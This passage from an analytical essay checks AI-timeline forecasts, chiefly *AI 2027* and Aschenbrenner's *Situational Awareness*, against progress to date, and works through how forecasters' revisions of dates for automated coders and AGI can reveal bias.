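The authors' next milestone is what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At a constant 75% of that pace it would take

21 / 0.75 = 28 months,

which leads to August 2027. At 60% it would take 35 months, until March 2028.

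The pace probably won't stay constant. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their projected start of rapid self-improvement from late 2027 to mid-2028. AI that speeds up research would have the opposite effect.

In August the authors also tried extrapolating uplift directly. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain over working without AI would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. He was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and task length gave similar dates. But all three used his own guesses as inputs, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming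 their existing views.

The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts, so a pace below 1 doesn't show that those forecasts were too early. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was 2030. The scenario reaches that milestone in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median was at least 57 months after publication, which implies a pace of at most 23 / 57 ≈ 0.40. If the true pace in February was 0.65, AI was behind the scenario but ahead of Lifland's forecast.

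### Independent gradings

Outsiders have reached very different verdicts on *AI 2027*. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken about six months, or 0.83 times the predicted pace. The writer noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

About a year after the scenario was published, an independent tracker listed 27 of the 53 predictions it covered as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. The person who runs the tracker noticed that technical progress was often later than the scenario predicted, while the dangers were arriving earlier. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a fictional AI in the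 scenario acquires comparable hacking skills.

The harshest assessment concerns the length of the tasks that AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario's curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times those that OpenAI reports for real work and 114 times those that Google reports. But estimates based on METR's benchmark are also 33 and 41 times too long by this standard. Dividing one set of ratios by the other gives

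111 / 33 ≈ 3.4 and 114 / 41 ≈ 2.8,

so the scenario is only about three times too high compared with the benchmark trend. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of three is a delay of about six months. Most of the gap lies between benchmark tasks and messy real work, and Naam reports that the gap is widening.

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is about a year older than *AI 2027*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible." A scorecard from mid-2026 grades eight of his main predictions:

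| Prediction | Verdict, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms together give a tenfold gain each year | On track |
| Investment heads toward a trillion dollars | Ahead |
| Open-source models fade, leaving the US a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
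| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early to grade |
| Superintelligence and decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Too early to grade |

Aschenbrenner's clear mistake was about competition between companies and countries. The best open models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, though a reader objected that this still left US companies with an advantage. The grader, who used an AI model for much of the research, also thought that revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of $100 billion a year. That judgment used figures from the spring, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $45 billion a year. By July their combined rate had reached $100 billion, so a grader working a few months later would have judged the revenue sketch less harshly.

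### What revisions reveal

Before the predicted dates arrive, a forecaster's revisions provide some evidence about bias. Someone who expects to forecast an earlier date next year should move the forecast earlier now. An unbiased forecaster's revisions should therefore have no predictable direction.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and expects the coming year's news either to raise this to 60% or to lower it to 30%. If *q* is the chance of the news that raises it, then

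0.6*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.4, so *q* = 1/3.

If revisions in one direction are larger, an unbiased forecaster must make them less often. Such a forecaster can therefore make a few large moves toward earlier dates, separated by longer periods of drifting later.

Even an unbiased forecaster's median year for AGI will tend to move later until AGI arrives. For example, if AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is about 6.6 years away. After a year without AGI, it is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date moves a year later. A long run of moves to earlier dates therefore suggests that the first forecasts were too late.

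| Forecaster | Milestone | Best guess or median (year of forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | Machine that far surpasses people | 1978 (1962), 1994 (1970) |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (2020), 2040 (2022) |
| Metaculus users | General AI | 2049 (2021), 2037 (2022), 2033 (2023) |
| Eli Lifland | AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (January 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (end of 2025), mid-2028 (spring 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) |

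Good moved his date later, and his first date was too early. Most of the recent forecasters moved theirs earlier. Metaculus users moved their median 16 years earlier between 2021 and 2023, which is strong evidence that their 2021 forecast was too late. It is not much evidence that their 2023 forecast was too late, because the median was 2033 again in February 2026. Cotra's one revision made her date ten years earlier, but we can infer little about bias from one revision.

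The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. They began moving them earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where they wrote with some satisfaction, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also moved to later dates in 2025 because that year's progress was not unusually fast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that AI now seemed less likely to take over AI research before 2028. This counts against the idea that people in AI safety treat all news as a reason for alarm.

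They revised their forecasts most in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's best estimate was that AI capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If acceleration is counted in doublings, the speed-up from AI is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. That figure put AI five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, which had been one of the scenario's least accurate.

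Even the most aggressive version of the authors' model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Three months later, all the authors thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If METR's estimate is right, the authors' August forecasts were too late, although critics had long said their forecasts were too early.

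However, the revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2. A result with a 4% chance under a model is also less surprising when forecasters track many measures. If they tracked 25 independent ones, they should expect about one result that unlikely.

Forecasters may also have responded too slowly before November or too strongly afterwards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, suspects both. He thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%. Forecasters who react too slowly have to revise their forecasts several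 times in the same direction, while those who overreact soon have to reverse them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, expects a reversal. METR's report measured how far AI has automated AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything. They think data from other fields will be hard to collect, which the report doesn't address. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the study, is more alarmed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* argues that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

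All these people were reacting to the same report, so their revisions are not independent evidence. Similarly, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably affected Metaculus users and AI researchers at the same time.

Changed definitions also make revisions harder to interpret. The *AI 2027* team has used AGI, the superhuman coder, the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher as its main milestone at different times, so readers can't treat its dates as a single series. Until August 2026 the team also left it unclear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and that change could make a date earlier without any news about AI. Grace and colleagues report a 2023 Metaculus median of 2039, not 2033, so the choice of question or month can change the median by six years.

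### Dates that are about to fall due

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, the earliest of these dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher explains why this seemed unlikely. The researcher gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise one, with intermediate steps that people could check. The main events of *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's date for AGI follow by the end of 2027.

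If those deadlines pass without AGI, the forecasters will have erred toward alarm, but the size of the error will matter. If AGI arrived in 2032, a forecast of 2027 would have been five years too early, and AI researchers' 2022 median forecast of 2060 would have been 28 years too late.
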